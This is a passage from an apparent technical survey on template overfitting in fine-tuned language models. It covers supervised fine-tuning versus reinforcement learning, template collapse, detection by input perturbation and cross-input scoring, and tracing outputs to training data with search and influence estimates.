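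Training used one rule and the test used another. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives the percentage of card games solved and of navigation steps taken correctly under the new rules:

| Task | Starting point | More supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
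|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The harm from supervised fine-tuning is much clearer than the benefit of reinforcement learning, which was only about 3 points in the card game. That benefit also depended on how many times the model could revise its answer after a checker assessed it. Its score under the new rule rose by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one.

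Reinforcement learning still required fine-tuning first, because the base model's rambling answers gave it nothing to reward. When Chu and colleagues started from a model that had already been fine-tuned too much, reinforcement learning could not repair it, and the model kept reverting to the training rule. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models (2026)* cites evidence that fine-tuning before reinforcement learning helps mainly when the base model is weak, and can do harm when it is strong.

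### The dispute over supervised fine-tuning

Several later papers attribute Chu and colleagues' result to the training data. Lin and colleagues replicated the result with fixed prompts, but report that supervised fine-tuning on varied prompts and worked solutions matched or beat reinforcement learning on their two games. However, the worked solutions came from a Qwen3-8B model already trained with reinforcement learning on each game, so the supervised fine-tuning also benefited from reinforcement learning. Their Sokoban results from training on answers alone do not have this problem, because a search program found the correct moves.

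*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* points out that the early comparisons used different conditions, and that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked solutions. It also distinguishes keeping old abilities from gaining new ones that transfer, which many comparisons mix.

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found another imbalance between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. Their reinforcement learning setup generated eight solutions to each problem, whereas the usual fine-tuning set contained only one. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, while fine-tuning on one solution per problem led to a lower score than reinforcement learning did.

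The researchers then matched the number of correct solutions the model had produced during reinforcement learning, about 39,000, and most of the gap disappeared. Adding about 98,000 incorrect solutions, to match the total number produced, closed the rest. Hou and colleagues suggest that the incorrect solutions helped because many of their intermediate steps were right. The best mixture beat reinforcement learning, but 90% of it came from a model that had been through reinforcement learning. The result shows that supervised fine-tuning can pass on what such a model has learned, but not that it can do without one.

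Some of the scores also appear to depend on how the answers were formatted. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1. Guessing would score about 10, so the scoring program probably could not find most of the model's answers. The averages may therefore be unreliable.

Hou and colleagues had a language model label the methods in the training solutions and found 138, many of them rare. Larger training sets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on those sets used the rare methods more often and solved more questions with them. This is a correlation, but it makes sense that a model that has seen several methods would rely less on any one of them.

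*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the loss rather than the data. The gradient of $-\log p$ is $-\nabla p / p$, so a training token with a probability of 0.01 has a weight of 100, while a nearly certain one has a weight of about 1. Unexpected tokens in the training answers can therefore have a large influence. Wu and colleagues remove this imbalance by multiplying each token's loss by its probability, and report better results than standard fine-tuning in mathematics, code and tasks with images. But reweighting tokens would probably not have helped Lin and colleagues' models, because the rules never changed and the models could fit the training data without using them.

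### Stock reasoning without example answers

Reinforcement learning can also produce stock reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained language models to act over several turns in tasks such as Sokoban and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid. They found template collapse, in which reasoning varies between attempts but hardly depends on the input.

Developers often monitor how much a model's outputs vary for each input, but this variation can stay high throughout. Wang and colleagues instead estimated how well one could identify an input from the model's reasoning. This estimate fell well before the success rate did. The reasoning also became shorter in all eight environments they examined.

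Template collapse is related to template overfitting but isn't the same, because the template need not come from a training example. It may carry over from earlier training or emerge as training reinforces the model's own attempts.

### What happens when rewards barely vary

Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to inputs on which every attempt earns about the same reward. For each input $x$, the model makes $G$ attempts, and training makes an attempt more likely if its reward beats the average for that input:

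$$g_{\text{task}}(x) = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} (R_i - \bar{R}) \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau_i \mid x)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is an attempt, $R_i$ is its reward and $\bar{R}$ is the average reward. If four of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, and the others earn 0, the differences from the average are +0.5 for the successes and −0.5 for the failures. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. In general, the size of $g_{\text{task}}$ cannot exceed a constant times the standard deviation of the rewards.

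The update also includes two regularisation terms, which apply to every input regardless of reward. One penalises the model for moving away from a reference version of itself, and the other encourages varied output. When rewards barely vary, these terms control the update, and Wang and colleagues argue that they gradually erase the differences between the model's reasoning on different inputs.

To test this, the researchers sorted inputs into six groups by how much their rewards varied. The task gradient was larger in groups with more variation, while the regularisation gradient was about the same in all six. That supports the first half of the argument.

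The second half is less certain. The reference model's own reasoning depends on the input, so pulling a model towards it need not make the reasoning generic. Changing the regularisation strength also affected how varied the reasoning was more than how much it depended on the input. Random noise may be just as important. The paper's main text describes the task gradient as nearly vanishing when rewards hardly vary, but a caption describes it as substantial, with almost no useful signal.

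A more direct experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on Sokoban four times, each time using only a quarter of the inputs at each step. The quarters ran from the inputs with the most reward variation to those with the least:

| Inputs used | Success (%) | Estimated input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Most reward variation | 21.1 | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5 | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7 | 0.81 |
| Least reward variation | 11.0 | 0.73 |

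Reward variation matters, but the experiment does not show that regularisation is the reason. Inputs with varied rewards are neither too easy nor too hard for the model, so the model may learn more from them.

### Filtering out uninformative inputs

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues ranked the inputs at each step by the variance of their rewards and kept the highest-ranked ones until they accounted for a set share of the total variance, typically 90%. This can discard most of the inputs. In one Sokoban experiment, it kept an average of 3.2 of 8 inputs.

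When Qwen2.5-3B was trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, filtering raised its best success rate during training from 12.9% to 28.9% in Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% in FrozenLake. Filtering made little difference on two mathematical tasks where the model already succeeded more than 90% of the time. It raised the average over the four tasks in all nine combinations of model and algorithm, by 0.8 to 6.9 points. In a separate Sokoban test, it also shortened each training step by 26% to 41%, because fewer inputs went into the update.

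With filtering, success fell in 8 of the 36 individual results, usually by about a point or less. The largest fall was 3.0 points, in FrozenLake. Filtering works best when some inputs have much more reward variation than others. If all inputs have similar variation, it mostly throws away data. It also fails when luck causes the variation. As Wang and colleagues made the movements in FrozenLake more random, the advantage of filtering shrank, and it had disappeared by the time 80% of the movement was random.

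Another comparison raises doubts about how much of the improvement comes from preventing template collapse. The researchers kept all the Sokoban inputs but used only the best and worst attempts at each. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but estimated input dependence fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering out whole inputs instead raised success to 23.6% and input dependence to 1.80. A model can therefore get better at a task while its reasoning becomes more generic, and some of the benefit of filtering may come simply from using each update on inputs the model can still learn from.

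## How can it be detected from inputs and outputs?

A developer who suspects template overfitting but cannot search the training data, for instance because another firm did the fine-tuning, can use three kinds of test. From least to most effort, the developer can count what recurs across outputs, change a fact in the input, or measure how well each output fits its own input compared with other inputs. These tests can show that an output ignores its input and that the base model behaves differently, but not that a suspicious phrase came from a training example.

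### Why standard evaluations miss it

A fine-tuned model can copy templates and still do well on the four measures developers usually use to judge it: its average score over several tasks, its loss on held-out examples, the overlap between its answers and reference answers, and ratings of its fluency.

An average rating across tasks can hide a failure on one of them. When Li and Liu's model got much worse at summaries but better at its other two tasks, its average rating fell only from 4.0 to 3.6.

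Held-out examples usually come from the same collection as the training examples and share its patterns. If every paragraph states revenue and every reference summary repeats it, the held-out loss doesn't measure whether the model can leave revenue out. Averaging also dilutes errors. Suppose a model gives the correct figure a probability of 0.01 in one of every ten summaries, each 30 tokens long. That token adds 4.6 to its summary's total loss but only 0.015 to the average loss per token. Raising the probability of a typical token from 0.80 to 0.82 lowers its loss by 0.025, so a small improvement in style would more than offset the error in the average.

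Held-out loss also measures how well the model predicts each token when given the correct preceding words. When the model generates its own summary, it may start a stock sentence that no reference summary contains, and the held-out loss does not measure what it writes next.

Overlap scores, fluency ratings and automatic format checks can all miss template overfitting. Overlap scores reward common phrases, and the CT model that had the best overlap with radiologists' reports reported none of the rarest findings. Fluency ratings can be high even when the content is false, since Li and Liu's fine-tuned models put invented sums into polished, professional prose. Wang and colleagues found reinforcement learning runs in which nearly every output had a valid format although the reasoning depended little on the input.

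### Counting what recurs

The simplest test looks for repetition across outputs for varied inputs. The developer lists the sums, names and longer phrases that occur in several outputs, excludes any that appear in the inputs, and counts how often the rest occur in the outputs of the fine-tuned model and the base model. Li and Liu suggest treating a numerical pattern as a sign of template injection if it appears in more than 10% of outputs regardless of the input.

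In Li and Liu's results, a 10% threshold would flag six of the 14 recurring phrases for the writing-only model and seven for the mixed model. It would miss "growth of 13%", which the writing-only model wrote instead of Nvidia's 142%, because the phrase appeared in only 7% of that model's summaries. A lower threshold would catch it but would also flag more harmless phrases. Li and Liu do not report how often the 10% threshold flags harmless phrases.

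Comparing the fine-tuned model's outputs with the base model's shows which phrases fine-tuning introduced, but some of those are intended. If a firm trains a model to open every summary with "In the past financial year", the phrase will appear in all of the fine-tuned model's outputs and perhaps none of the base model's. Repeated values are better evidence of overfitting than repeated wording, because unrelated companies rarely have the same revenue.

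Detection also depends on the number of outputs checked. A figure that the model uses in 10% of outputs has a 97% chance of appearing at least twice in a batch of 50, but only a 26% chance in a batch of 10. Templates that apply to few inputs are easier to miss. If the firm's model gives €4.2 million only to food distributors, and these make up 2% of the inputs, the figure cannot appear in more than 2% of the outputs. Counting separately within each industry would reveal the repetition.

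Counting also misses inventions that never repeat. To catch those, a program has to compare each claim with the input, as Li and Liu's did. Their check against two human annotators gives its error rates:

| What the program looked for | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with a currency | 13.0% | 1.1% |
| Amounts without a currency | 3.8% | 46.6% |
| Vaguer claims, such as stable debt | 12.0% | 45.7% |

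The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that the program flagged, and the miss rate is the share of faulty outputs that it passed. Both rates exclude outputs on which the annotators disagreed. Those are probably the hardest cases, so the true error rates may be higher.

A false-alarm rate of 13% matters little when a model invents sums in most of its summaries, but it would make most flags wrong when a developer monitors a model that rarely does. If 10 of 1,000 summaries contained an invented sum, the program would flag those 10 and about 129 good summaries, so only 7% of its flags would be correct. Better matching of number formats would reduce false alarms, since formatting caused most of them for currency sums.

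### Changing the input

A more direct test changes or removes a fact that the answer depends on and leaves the rest of the input alone. Suppose a paragraph gives a company's revenue as €6.8 million. One version changes the figure to €7.3 million, and another omits it. A model that uses the paragraph should report the new figure for the first version and give no revenue figure for the second. Running the base model on the same versions shows whether fine-tuning caused any failure.

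Removing a figure from the input and changing it are both useful tests because they expose different faults. Only removal exposes a model that copies a figure correctly when the paragraph has one but invents one when it does not. Half of Li and Liu's passages contained no absolute amounts, so their test was in effect a large-scale removal test. Changing the figure exposes a model that gives its usual value instead of the one in the paragraph. Shaib and colleagues applied the same idea to wording, using prompt variants that kept a sentence's grammar but destroyed its meaning.

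A lower score on altered inputs does not by itself establish template overfitting, because the alteration may have made the task harder or stranger. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same reasoning tasks with familiar and with fictitious content. When models failed the fictitious version of a question, they rarely gave the answer that would have been right in the familiar one, so direct recall was not the main cause of those failures. The study concerns facts already stored in the models' weights, not answers learned in one round of fine-tuning, but the same caution applies to tests of fine-tuned models.

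The tester should therefore record what the model writes when it is wrong. In the card game described earlier, the wrong answers fitted the old rule, which is much stronger evidence of a template than the fall in the score. If the model gives €4.2 million in its summary of the altered paragraph, and gives that figure for other companies too, this suggests a template. If it gives €73 million, a copying error is more likely.

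How the prompt presents the changed fact can also affect the result. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) studies prompts that contradict a model's memory, and varies how authoritative the contradicting claim sounds. In its opening example, the claim in the prompt is purple where the model's memory favours green, and the model's answer depends on how authoritative the claim sounds. If a tester attributes the new revenue figure to an anonymous blog, a model may have a sensible reason to ignore it. The tester can avoid this problem by changing only the digits.

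Other text in the prompt may also affect the output. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) tests whether a model's ability to continue a training text depends on what precedes it: nothing, the most closely related document in a collection, or the least related one. That experiment requires pieces of the training set, but a tester can apply the same three conditions to any input. This is most useful for products that add retrieved documents to each prompt, because the model might behave differently there than it does on bare paragraphs.

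Changing the input reveals failures only for the facts that someone thinks to change. An edit can also make the passage inconsistent, for example if revenue rises tenfold while the text still describes a quiet year. Each output still has to be checked against its own version of the passage, because an answer may change without becoming faithful. If the model replaces one stock figure with another when the revenue is deleted from the passage, comparing the two outputs would suggest that it had responded to the input.

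### Scoring outputs against other inputs

Cross-input scoring in effect tests whether shuffled outputs could be matched to the inputs that produced them, and the tester does not have to choose a fact. Wang and colleagues developed their version to monitor reinforcement learning, but the calculation works for the outputs of any language model.

Take $P$ inputs and generate $G$ outputs for each. Let $Z_{i,k}$ be output number $k$ for input $X_i$. A scoring model then computes the log-likelihood of every output under every input:

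$$L_{i,k,j} = \log p_\theta(Z_{i,k} \mid X_j)$$

The scoring model generates nothing at this stage. It reads input $X_j$ followed by the finished output, and the log-probabilities of the output's tokens add up to $L_{i,k,j}$. Dividing by the number of tokens in the output, $|Z_{i,k}|$, gives two scores:

$$\text{matched}_{i,k} = \frac{L_{i,k,i}}{|Z_{i,k}|}$$

$$\text{marginal}_{i,k} = \frac{1}{|Z_{i,k}|} \log\left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} e^{L_{i,k,j}}\right)$$

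The matched score measures how likely the output is given its own input. The marginal score measures how likely it would be if the input were a random choice from the batch. The average difference between them estimates input dependence, or the mutual information between inputs and outputs:

$$\hat{I}(X;Z) = \overline{\text{matched}} - \overline{\text{marginal}}$$

The bars denote averages over all $PG$ outputs.

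A simpler measure, retrieval accuracy, is the share of outputs that score highest under their own input:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{PG}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{k=1}^{G} \mathbf{1}\left[i = \arg\max_j L_{i,k,j}\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the best-fitting input is the right one and 0 otherwise. If outputs carry no information about their inputs, accuracy falls to the chance level of $1/P$, which is 12.5% for 8 inputs and 1.56% for 64. This known baseline makes retrieval accuracy easy to interpret, although it doesn't measure how much better the right input fits than the others.

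### A worked example

Suppose there are three inputs, and consider three possible outputs of ten tokens each. The table gives their log-likelihoods and the resulting scores per token:

| Own input | Second input | Third input | Matched | Marginal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −30 | −30 | −1.000 | −1.110 | +0.110 |
| −10 | −10 | −10 | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0 |
| −14 | −10 | −30 | −1.400 | −1.108 | −0.292 |

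In the top row, the output fits only its own input. The two scores of −30 contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the average likelihood is about $e^{-10}/3$. Its logarithm is −11.10, or −1.110 per token, and the difference is +0.110.

The output in the middle row fits every input equally well, as a stock sentence would, so its difference is zero and a reader cannot tell which input produced it.

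The output in the bottom row fits the second input about 55 times ($e^4$) better than its own. The negative difference is a sign of a mismatch, and the individual scores show which input the output fits better. If the output is a summary that gives revenue as €4.2 million, the tester can check whether the second paragraph contains that figure.

The value of +0.110 is the highest possible for three inputs and ten tokens, because the difference cannot exceed $\log P / |Z_{i,k}|$. For a 100-token output, the limit would be 0.011. A model with shorter outputs can therefore appear to depend more on its inputs. This complicates monitoring for template collapse, because reasoning also tends to get shorter as collapse sets in. Wang and colleagues define a version for whole outputs that does not divide by length. In the example, it gives +1.10, 0 and −2.92.

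### What cross-input scoring misses

An output can be easy to match to its input and still contain a template. The summary in the opening example mentions the distributor's two new depots, which would identify the right paragraph even though the revenue figure is invented. The figure is only a few tokens long, so it has little effect on the total score. Scoring the suspicious sentence separately would give a clearer result.

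The choice of inputs also affects the scores. Even faithful outputs are hard to match to their inputs when the inputs are almost identical. If the inputs come from different industries, a single word such as "depots" may be enough to make the match, so a batch made up entirely of food distributors would be a stricter test for the firm's model.

The number of scores to compute grows with the square of the number of inputs. For a set the size of Li and Liu's, with 240 passages and one summary each, a full comparison requires 57,600 scores. Splitting the passages into ten batches of 24 would reduce this to 5,760, but each summary would then be compared with only 23 wrong passages instead of 239.

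### Why entropy misses the failure

Entropy measures how varied a model's outputs are. Mutual information connects the variety across all inputs with the variety for a given input:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z \mid X)$$

The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ equals $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, where $H(Z)$ is the entropy of outputs over all inputs and $H(Z \mid X)$ is the entropy that remains once the input is known. Developers who track only $H(Z \mid X)$ therefore cannot tell whether $I(X;Z)$ has fallen. In cross-input scoring, the negative of the average matched score estimates $H(Z \mid X)$, and the negative of the average marginal score estimates $H(Z)$. In the top two rows of the worked example, the matched score is −1, so the estimated $H(Z \mid X)$ is 1 in both. Only the difference between the matched and marginal scores distinguishes the faithful output from the stock one.

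Wang and colleagues distinguish four states of a model's reasoning:

| | High input dependence | Low input dependence |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy for each input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Low entropy for each input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

A fall in entropy may mean that the model has settled on one good answer for each input, or that it gives nearly the same answer to all of them.

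They also prove a bound on how much a template reduces mutual information. If a model draws a share $\alpha$ of its outputs from a distribution that ignores the input, and the rest from its original distribution, the new mutual information is at most $1-\alpha$ times the old. If half the outputs come from a template, at least half the mutual information is lost, however varied the template's wording.

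Wang and colleagues compared the measures by varying three training settings and ranking the runs by success rate and by each measure. The best-performing estimate of input dependence had a moderate rank correlation with success, +0.39, while the correlations for the entropy measures ranged from −0.11 to −0.14. Part of the +0.39 correlation may come from the choice of settings, because one of them, filtering out uninformative inputs, raised both input dependence and success.

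Individual runs on Sokoban show that retrieval accuracy and success rate can be only loosely related. One run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.36 and a success rate of 0.45. Another, which selected training inputs by the length of the model's outputs, had a retrieval accuracy of 0.91 but a success rate of only 0.16. Reasoning can closely reflect the details of a puzzle and still lead to the wrong move, so high input dependence is not evidence that a model's outputs are correct. Low input dependence is still a reason to inspect them.

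### Which model should do the scoring?

Wang and colleagues used the model being trained to score its own outputs, so they needed no second model. They note that the scores estimate true entropy and mutual information only if the scorer matches the model that produced the outputs. But a close match can be a drawback when testing for template overfitting, because the scorer then has the same fault the tester is looking for.

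Suppose the fine-tuned model has learned to associate food distributors with €4.2 million. It may give that figure a log-likelihood of −1 after any paragraph about a food distributor and −12 after one about a software company. In a mixed batch, the figure then appears to depend strongly on the input because it depends on the industry, even though nothing in the paragraph supports it.

A base model has not learned this association, so it might give the figure −12 after both paragraphs if neither states it, and −1 after a paragraph that does. A high score from the fine-tuned model and a low one from the base model would suggest that fine-tuning, not the paragraph, made the figure likely. A stock sentence that the fine-tuned model rates highly after every input is easier to detect, because even the fine-tuned model gives a difference near zero.

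The base model's scores are a useful second check, but they can be biased. The model may give a high score to a famous company's revenue because it learned the figure in pre-training, even though the passage omits it. It may also give low scores to everything written in an unfamiliar house style, so the tester should compare its scores across inputs rather than treat them as measures of quality. If a raw pre-trained model handles the prompt badly, an instruction-tuned model from another developer may work better. Scoring with a separate model requires only the output text, so it works even when the fine-tuned model's owner does not reveal token probabilities.

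### Reading a document or remembering it

All these tests are less reliable when the model's memory and the input agree. If the paragraph gives revenue of €4.2 million and the firm's model writes the same figure, the summary is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model used the paragraph. A model that ignored the paragraph could get the next company's revenue wrong.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for systems that retrieve a document and add it to the prompt. When the document was also in the pre-training data, the model could produce the same text from either source. They compared each model's behaviour with and without the document to try to tell whether the model had probably seen it in pre-training.

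The researchers tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 250 Wikipedia passages. Passages from before March 2017 counted as seen, and those from after February 2018 counted as unseen. One set of measurements used the generated text and token probabilities. Another used the models' internal states and recorded how far the document shifted the state in a particular direction at selected layers.

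Yu and colleagues report their results as areas under the curve, or AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random seen passage higher than a random unseen one, so guessing gives 0.5. Classifiers using text and token probabilities had an average AUC of 0.579. Adding internal states raised the AUC to between 0.71 and 0.95, depending on the model. Yu and colleagues do not give a false-alarm rate for a working threshold, which a developer would need before using the method as an alarm.

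The method detects whether a model has seen a document before, not which source it used for an answer. This limits what the near-chance result for outputs can show. A model may read the supplied document carefully whether or not it has seen it before, and its outputs would then look alike in both cases because it did not rely on memory.

The internal signal may not come from exposure either. The seen passages are all older than the unseen ones, so a classifier could be responding to newer names and events. Matching the two groups by topic changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in three models, but the groups were not matched by date. On another Wikipedia dataset, the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to seen and unseen texts coming from different sources, but a difference in source would normally make two groups easier to tell apart.

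A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by using a paragraph whose figure differs from the model's usual one. If the paragraph contains €7.3 million and the model usually writes €4.2 million, the figure in the summary shows which one the model used.

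## How can a copied answer be traced to its training example?

A developer who has the fine-tuning data can do more than test inputs and outputs. The firm in the opening example could search its 2,000 training pairs for "€4.2 million", estimate how much each pair contributed to the faulty summary, or retrain the model without the suspected pairs. Searching takes seconds but finds only pairs with similar text. Retraining takes longer, but it is the only one of these methods that directly tests whether the pairs caused the answer.

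### Searching the training set

Exact string search looks for stretches of the output that appear word for word in the training data. It is practical even for very large datasets. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that takes an average of 4.5 seconds to compare a response of about 450 tokens with the full training data of the OLMo models, including the fine-tuning sets.

A match shows that the model could have learned the words from that example, but a failed search is less conclusive because small changes break a long match into short pieces. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. For passages of more than 15 tokens, the remaining pieces matched many files and the true source no longer ranked first. A new company name in the middle of a stock sentence could have the same effect.

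Ranked word search tolerates such changes better. BM25, a standard search-engine formula, scores each training example by the words it shares with the query, giving rare words more weight. Embedding search turns each text into a vector and returns the examples with the most similar vectors, so it can find a paraphrase that shares few words with the query. Both methods can miss the source. In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the sources that experts named had low average similarity to the test prompts.

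In a fact-tracing test in *DATE-LM* (2025), BM25 placed 78% to 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, depending on the model. Search by the model's own representations placed only 12% to 45% there. BM25 works well for facts because they contain rare names. It would have far fewer rare words to match in a phrase like "operating cash flow of USD".

### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence estimates address the causal question without retraining: how would the prediction change if one example had been missing from the training set? The usual formula is

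$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training example, $z'$ is the suspicious output with its prompt, and both gradients use the final weights. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the weights, and it describes how sharply the loss curves. A positive score means the example made the output more likely. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the output's loss if that example is left out.

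Without $H^{-1}$, the formula is a dot product of gradients. Multiplied by the learning rate, it approximates how much one training step on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. The TracIn method sums these products over checkpoints saved during training.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the output's gradient is (1, 1), and the Hessian has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Training example | Gradient | Plain product | With inverse Hessian |
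|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The plain product ranks A first, but the full formula ranks B first because the loss rises steeply when the first weight moves. Even without A, the remaining examples would keep that weight almost where it was. In a training set of 2,000 examples, leaving out B would raise the output's loss by 0.0005 and lower the output's probability by about 0.05%. A real source can have an effect this small when dozens of other examples teach the model the same thing.

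For a language model, the Hessian is far too large to invert, so methods such as EK-FAC and TRAK approximate it. The formula also assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption and that the standard fixes change what the score estimates.

Memorised text causes a further problem, because tokens that the model already predicts well have tiny gradients. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compare the ordinary loss with the negative log-odds, $-\log[p/(1-p)]$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token:

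$$\nabla L_{\text{ordinary}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

When the model assigns a figure a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only 1% of the log-odds gradient, so a well-learned figure adds little to its example's score.

### How well the estimates work

Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it placed fewer than 10% of them in its top 50. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. When they added documents that imitated the test question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK found almost none of the true sources.

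Those conditions resemble the data behind template overfitting, in which many examples repeat the same content and others share only its form. It helped a great deal to use log-odds gradients and to score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of averaging over all of them. In one difficult setting, the share of true sources that the plain gradient product found rose from 1% to 100%. BM25 did well without any changes, but each function had a unique name for it to match.

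They also removed the top-ranked documents from a separate collection of facts and retrained the model. When they removed the most documents, using log-odds gradients increased the resulting drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK, and the two changes together increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The main comparison of methods, before these retraining tests, took about 2,400 GPU-hours.

A more common test removes random parts of the training set, retrains, and correlates the predicted changes in loss with the actual ones. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, report these results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters:

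| Method | Correlation | Time for 487 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.39 | 20 hours |
| LoRIF (compressed gradients) | 0.34 | 287 seconds |
| Plain gradient product | 0.06 | 210 seconds |
| Embedding similarity | 0.01 | 0.15 seconds |

LoRIF's speed depends on storing gradients in advance, which took 511 GiB here. In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues removed 50 examples one at a time and retrained with 50 random seeds. LoRIF's correlation with the measured effects was 0.40, which makes it useful for shortlisting training examples that may have produced an answer but too weak to confirm that any one of them did.

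*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates the influence exactly by working backwards through every training step. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned with LoRA, its predictions of the effect of removing a random 1% of the data had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. However, tracing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

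Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, obtained correlations above 0.99 with the same method on a 92-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages. They also tried to cover 500 outputs with fewer than 500 backward passes through training. The correlation was 0.39 with 50 passes and 0.55 with 100.

The near-perfect figures come from rerunning the same training, with the same order of examples and the same random choices, after removing a random sample of examples. Tracing a template instead means removing a group of similar examples, whose joint effect may differ from the sum of their separate scores. Ilyas and Engstrom also found that accuracy declined as they removed more data.

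A high score also doesn't show what the model learned from an example. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence estimates ranked those sentences highly. For one pattern, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both names in the fact, such as Paris and France. Most of the others mentioned only one of the names, and some shared only wording such as "capital of". Likewise, the model might have copied the €4.2 million from a top-ranked summary in the firm's training set, or it might only have learned from that summary to end with a revenue figure.

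### Removing the suspects

For a small fine-tuning set, retraining can take less compute than an exact influence estimate, because it needs one new run and the estimate needs three to five. In a closely related experiment, described in *Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models*, Ladhak, Durmus and Hashimoto (2022) fine-tuned BART, an earlier language model, to summarise *New York Times* articles. They found that 18.1% of its summaries named a person the article did not mention.

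The researchers corrected 20 of these summaries by hand. They then looked for training examples that made the wrong version more likely than the corrected one. This contrast matters because an example can raise the probability of a whole summary without having anything to do with the mistake in it. They removed 50,000 examples chosen by each of several methods and retrained:

| How they chose the examples | Summaries with an invented name (%) |
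|---|---|
| No removal | 18.1 |
| TracIn | 17.9 |
| BM25 | 14.8 |
| Embedding similarity | 14.3 |
| Contrast with corrected summaries | 5.2 |

The TracIn result is a useful control because it shows that removing 50,000 examples does not by itself fix the problem. The experiment is good evidence that the model learned to add names from certain training summaries, but it does not show that the model copied any particular name from them.

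In another experiment that comes closer to that, Ladhak and colleagues changed "England" to "China" in some training summaries of articles about England, and made three similar swaps. They therefore knew which examples were responsible when the retrained model wrongly wrote "China". On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the altered examples, their contrast method scored 0.93, BM25 0.13 and TracIn 0.03.

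### Why a match is not proof of origin

A model may produce the same output even when it is trained without the matching example. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on 33.6 billion tokens. They found 151,598 training passages, each 50 tokens long, that the 1.6-billion-parameter model could finish word for word from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model, which still completed about 40% of them.

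Near-duplicates were the main reason. The researchers searched the training data for variants of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found some for each one. When they deleted all text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1%. Many of the passages it still completed were predictable patterns, such as a count in Roman numerals, that a model can continue without having seen the exact passage.

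Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can reproduce a text that a string search would not find in its training data. They took recent texts that the models had almost certainly never seen and fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models on up to 2,000 distorted copies of each. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the originals verbatim even when about half the tokens in the copies were replaced at random.

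These results matter most for phrases that are common in a field. If 300 training summaries contain "operating cash flow of USD", a search returns 300 possible sources, and if one is deleted, the model can still learn the phrase from the other 299. The phrase also appears in many company reports that may have been in the base model's pre-training data.

A match rate needs a baseline. Ghosh and colleagues found 72% of mistaken phrases in the training set, but they give no baseline for comparison. If 65% of correct phrases of similar length also occurred there, the 72% would be weak evidence of copying, but if only 20% did, chance would be a poor explanation for the matches.

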